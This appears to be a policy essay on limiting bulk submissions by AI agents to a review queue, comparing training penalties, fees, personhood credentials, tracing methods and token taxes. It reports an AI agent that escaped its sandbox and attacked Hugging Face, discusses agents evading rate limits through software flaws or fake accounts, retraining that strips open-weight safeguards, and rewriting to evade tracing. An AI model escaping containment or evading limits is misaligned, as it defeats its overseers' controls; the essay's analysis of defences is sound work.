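An operator whose submission is worth $5 gets $5 if its agent sends it and nothing if the agent holds it back. If all 200 agents carry the penalty, 150 operators have their submissions held back and together lose $562.50 a day, an average of $3.75 each. Writing even the most expensive message in the earlier table costs only 20 cents, so a developer that trains its agents with the penalty could not make up this loss even by giving them away.

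Operators whose agents are restrained by the penalty have the most to gain from switching. If 40 of them switch, the queue receives 90 submissions and the damage is about $608, compared with $480 when the 40 unpenalised agents are a random sample. If all 150 switch, a quarter of the agents still have the penalty, but it no longer prevents any submissions. The share of agents with a penalty can therefore overstate the protection it provides.

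An operator can't avoid a fee charged at the queue by switching models, and an agent that ignores the fee wastes the operator's money. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to sell agents that weigh the fee properly.

Operators who switch to an open-weight model lose little capability. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index it used, which combines many tests of ability, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months. The lag in cyber capabilities is longer, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models*, which lists its findings up to October 2026.

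Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed models. A lag of a few months hardly matters to an operator who wants to fill a review queue, because older and smaller models can already write submissions, though it may matter to one who needs the most capable model available.

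### Retraining an open-weight model

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to act against its developer's intentions, so the behavior it learned from training penalties lasts only as long as the people running the model want to keep it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to build safeguards that survive retraining. Deliberate retraining has repeatedly undone the best methods within dozens of steps, where a step is one small update to the model's parameters. Inventors of tougher safeguards often report that theirs withstand retraining on thousands of examples, but when other researchers tested such safeguards, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps. Safeguards that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

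Removing dangerous material before training works better than adding safeguards afterward. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models with post-training safeguards.

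Filtering would not help much with the review queue. Casper and colleagues conclude that it protects durably when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a tendency, such as refusing harmful requests. Holding back a $5 submission is also a tendency, and an agent needs no special knowledge to overload the queue, since the 200th submission takes the same skill as the first.

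In November 2025, the review *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described protections for open-weight models as still immature. A year later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) said some promising methods had still not been demonstrated on frontier-sized models. Few developers check how well their own safeguards hold up. As far as Casper and colleagues know, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported testing it against deliberate retraining before release.

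Some protection remains because many users have neither the skill nor a reason to remove a safeguard, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Operators who flood a queue by accident, for example through a faulty stopping condition, would probably run the model as they found it. If only one operator in ten looked for an unpenalised version, the queue would receive 65 submissions and still be worth $177 a day. Skill is a weak barrier, though, because one person can retrain a model and share the result. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight language models retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

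A developer also can't correct a mistake in weights that others have already downloaded. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b in this way, because that model has more than 3 million downloads a month. If the number of operators grows to 800 and the right penalty rises to $9.23, the developer of a hosted model can retrain it and replace the old version for every customer. Existing copies of an open-weight model would keep the $7.50 penalty, unless someone had removed it.

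Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses before they publish the weights. Staged release is less informative about cumulative harm, because a small trial causes little of it. In the queue, 20 unpenalised agents would cause $30 of damage a day, compared with $3,000 for 200 agents.

### Cheap identities

Registering under more names can help an operator get past a limit at the queue, though retraining a model doesn't. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claimed to have 1.5 million agents in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the security company Wiz traced these to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook had no real safeguards against mass registration.

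If the queue allowed each account one submission every four days, an operator with 88 accounts could send 22 a day. Platforms often try to prevent people from opening many accounts by texting a code to a phone number, but vendors sell verified numbers in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

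| Country | Average price of one verification | Cost of three extra accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.24 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.30 |
| United States | $0.26 | $0.78 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $9.72 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $14.79 |

An operator limited to one submission every four days needs three extra accounts to submit daily. If each submission is worth $5, the extra accounts bring in $15 every four days, which covers their cost even in Japan. Accounts cost more in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are more expensive there and require photo identification to buy. Some purchases also fail, and when the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another.

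The cost of an account also works like a small entry fee. If the owner closes each account after one worthless submission, a sender pays 26 cents per submission at the American price. That is about a thirtieth of the Pigouvian charge and would deter only about five of the original 200 operators.

A fee per submission doesn't have this weakness, because an operator with 88 accounts still pays for every submission. A cap on the total also holds, but extra accounts affect who gets the permits. If the owner gives out 50 free permits a day by lottery, and one operator enters 88 accounts against 199 operators with one each, that operator wins about 15 permits a day on average. Auctioning the permits avoids this problem, since a bidder gains nothing by bidding under several names.

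### One credential per person

An owner who prefers a quota to a fee needs a way to recognise people who return under new names. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. An issuer such as a government checks each applicant, for example in person or against a document, and gives each person at most one credential. When the holder registers with a website, their device proves cryptographically that it has a valid credential, without revealing which one. The site then knows the holder by a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but is different on every other site.

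The queue's owner could therefore limit each person's submissions and ban anyone who broke the rules. A person could also use the credential to vouch for an AI agent. If the agent caused harm and its owner did nothing, the site could suspend the owner's right to vouch for agents. Adler and colleagues expect that if honest operators vouch for their agents voluntarily, people will grow suspicious of agents without a credential behind them.

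The credential protects privacy because the issuer can't follow the holder's activity and websites can't link their records, even if they all cooperate. This also stops websites from adding up what one person does across them. If a person's agent sends one submission to each of 500 independent queues, each owner sees only one submission. If one host ran all the queues, it could count the submissions under one pseudonym, as GitHub could across projects that set separate limits.

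Credentials also don't limit how many people take part, so under a per-person quota the total still grows with the number of operators. People who never use the queue could rent out their credentials. Someone whose submissions are worth $5 each could pay up to $1.25 a day to rent a credential that allows one more submission every four days.

Adler and colleagues discuss several drawbacks of these credentials. Around 850 million people have no official identification, so a system that required it could shut them out of services. People might speak less freely if they feared that their credential could be linked to their name, even if it couldn't. Readers might also dismiss comments from people who chose not to use a credential. An issuer could gain a great deal of power over who takes part online. Having several issuers would reduce that power, but a person might then get a credential from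 each, which would break the limit of one per person.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

Another approach is to find out who is behind an agent after it has caused trouble. Chocron and colleagues describe a way to connect what the victim saw with the account records of the firm that hosts the model:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it and records the time.
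2. The investigator asks each model host to search its logs for that content within a narrow period around that time.
3. The host ranks the sessions that match and identifies the accounts behind them.
4. The host warns or suspends the account, or passes the information on through a legal process.

A unique reference code is enough to identify an operator who isn't hiding. In tests with conversations and simulated hacking exercises, Chocron and colleagues found every code they had planted. Such a code would identify the owner of a badly configured price monitor, for instance, if the agent's software passed it on to the model.

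An operator who is hiding can rewrite incoming text before the model sees it, which destroys the code. The investigator then plants several ordinary features instead, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a page, and the host looks for sessions with most of them. With five planted features, Chocron and colleagues measured these rates:

| Type of agent | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
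|---|---|---|---|
| Web reading | 96.9% | 96.2% | 10.6% |
| Conversation | 96.4% | 83.1% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 3.6% |

False matches are a serious weakness. If 1,000 other conversations were under way during the search period, a 1.5% error rate would wrongly add 15 sessions to the list. The higher error rate for web-reading agents would add 106. A stricter test with nine features matched only 0.2% of unmarked conversations but missed about a fifth of the marked ones.

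An operator who knew every possible feature and rewrote each one reduced detection in conversations from 96.4% to 19.2%. With nine features instead of five, 84.7% of conversations stayed traceable. The rewriting in that test removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers, which would make most agents worse at their work.

Tracing also reduces customers' privacy, because the host has to keep records of what their agents read, linked to their accounts. The search takes place inside the host, so the investigator doesn't see unrelated conversations. Chocron and colleagues want hosts to accept requests only from authorised parties, log those requests and review every match before acting. Those reviews take staff time, so it makes more sense to trace someone running 88 accounts than someone who sent one unwanted submission.

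The method can find an operator who uses an open-weight model through a commercial host. If the operator runs the model on their own machines, no outside company has a log to search.

### Harm that no gate catches

Even a well-designed limit protects only the place that adopts it. Suppose two identical queues have 200 agents each, a submission is worth the same to its operator in either, and the damage in each is $3,000 a day. If one owner introduces the $7.50 fee, all 200 operators there move their agents to the free queue. The first queue's damage falls to zero, but the second now receives 400 submissions and its damage rises to $12,000 a day, twice the previous total for both. If both owners charge the fee, each queue receives 50 submissions and the total damage is $375 a day.

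Some shared resources have no owner who could charge for their use. If agents send enough convincing but worthless messages, people may stop answering strangers, including genuine senders. Recipients can filter their own mail, but nobody can charge senders for wearing down people's general willingness to reply. Likewise, nobody is in a position to charge for the gradual effects of long-term chatbot use that Li, Jiang and Liu study, because only the user and the chatbot take part in the conversation. Developers can reduce such harms through training, at least among users who keep the model as released.

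A capable agent may also get around a limit. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Rate limits, like sandboxes, are enforced by software, and an agent determined to complete its task might look for a flaw in that software or open new accounts.

Training could help by penalizing agents for evading a limit. Developers could set this penalty without forecasting how many agents will use the queue, because breaking into a counter or registering a false account is a violation whatever the other agents do, and it happens within a single episode. Retraining could undo the effect of this penalty too, so the queue's owner would still need secure software.

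### Where to put the limit

A limit can be applied at the resource that agents use, at the company that hosts the model, or at the cloud company that rents out the computers.

| Place | What it can count | Agents it covers | How operators can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The queue | Submissions to that queue | All, whatever model they run on | Sending elsewhere |
| Model host | Each account's model use for all purposes | Those that use its service | Another host, or an open-weight model they run themselves |
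| Cloud company | Rented computing, and tokens where it can verify them | Those that run on its machines | Their own hardware |

A model host can see that one account is drafting submissions for hundreds of projects, which no single project can. But how well a host's limit protects the queue depends on whether its competitors set limits too. Suppose five hosts each serve 40 of the queue's agents, and four of them each limit their customers to a combined 10 submissions a day. If the fifth sets no limit, the queue receives 80 submissions, which cause $480 of damage, the same as when 80% of agents had a training penalty. Customers of the four hosts with limits also have a reason to move to the fifth.

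A law that applied to all hosts would remove that reason. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose one kind of levy, a tax on the tokens that AI models process, to replace government revenue if AI reduces how much taxable work people do. At a 10% rate, an AI company that billed a customer $1 would owe 10 cents in tax.

The cloud company would run the model for the AI company, count the tokens and report the tax due. An AI company could save tax by under-reporting tokens, so Irwin and colleagues suggest three checks. The cloud company would first try to verify the count without access to the model's inner workings. If that failed, it would charge according to the average use for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model itself. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two checks are still unsolved problems, so for now the tax would need audits, which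 companies may resist because they expose trade secrets.

The tax would depend on where the customer is, so an AI company couldn't avoid it by moving its servers abroad. But it would be a poor remedy for harm, because the operator's country would collect the money, while the volunteers who were harmed might live in another.

The proposal also leaves out many agents. It exempts AI companies below a revenue threshold, which could include small hosts of open-weight models. It taxes only final consumption, so a business that uses agents in its work might pay nothing.

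Even where a token tax applied, it would be a poor substitute for a fee at the queue. A 10% tax would add 2 cents to a carefully researched message that costs 20 cents to write. Adding $7.50 would require a 3,750% tax, which would apply equally to agents that never use the queue.

Irwin and colleagues also consider taxing computation, which might be easier to audit. But if a model became twice as efficient, the tax on the same text would halve, even though the volunteers would need just as long to read a submission. The researchers prefer the token tax but would accept a combination of the two.

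A country acting alone might also struggle to introduce either tax. When European countries began taxing digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues therefore suggest that groups of countries act together.

An operator who runs an open-weight model on private machines would escape both the token count and any limit set by a model host. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem for their proposal and recommend research into an international register of advanced AI chips and ways for the chips to report their use. These measures might detect a company with a large data centre, but would probably miss a small model running on an ordinary laptop, which is enough to write the simplest kind of bulk message. The queue's owner could still charge that operator $7.50 for each submission without knowing which model wrote it or where the model ran.
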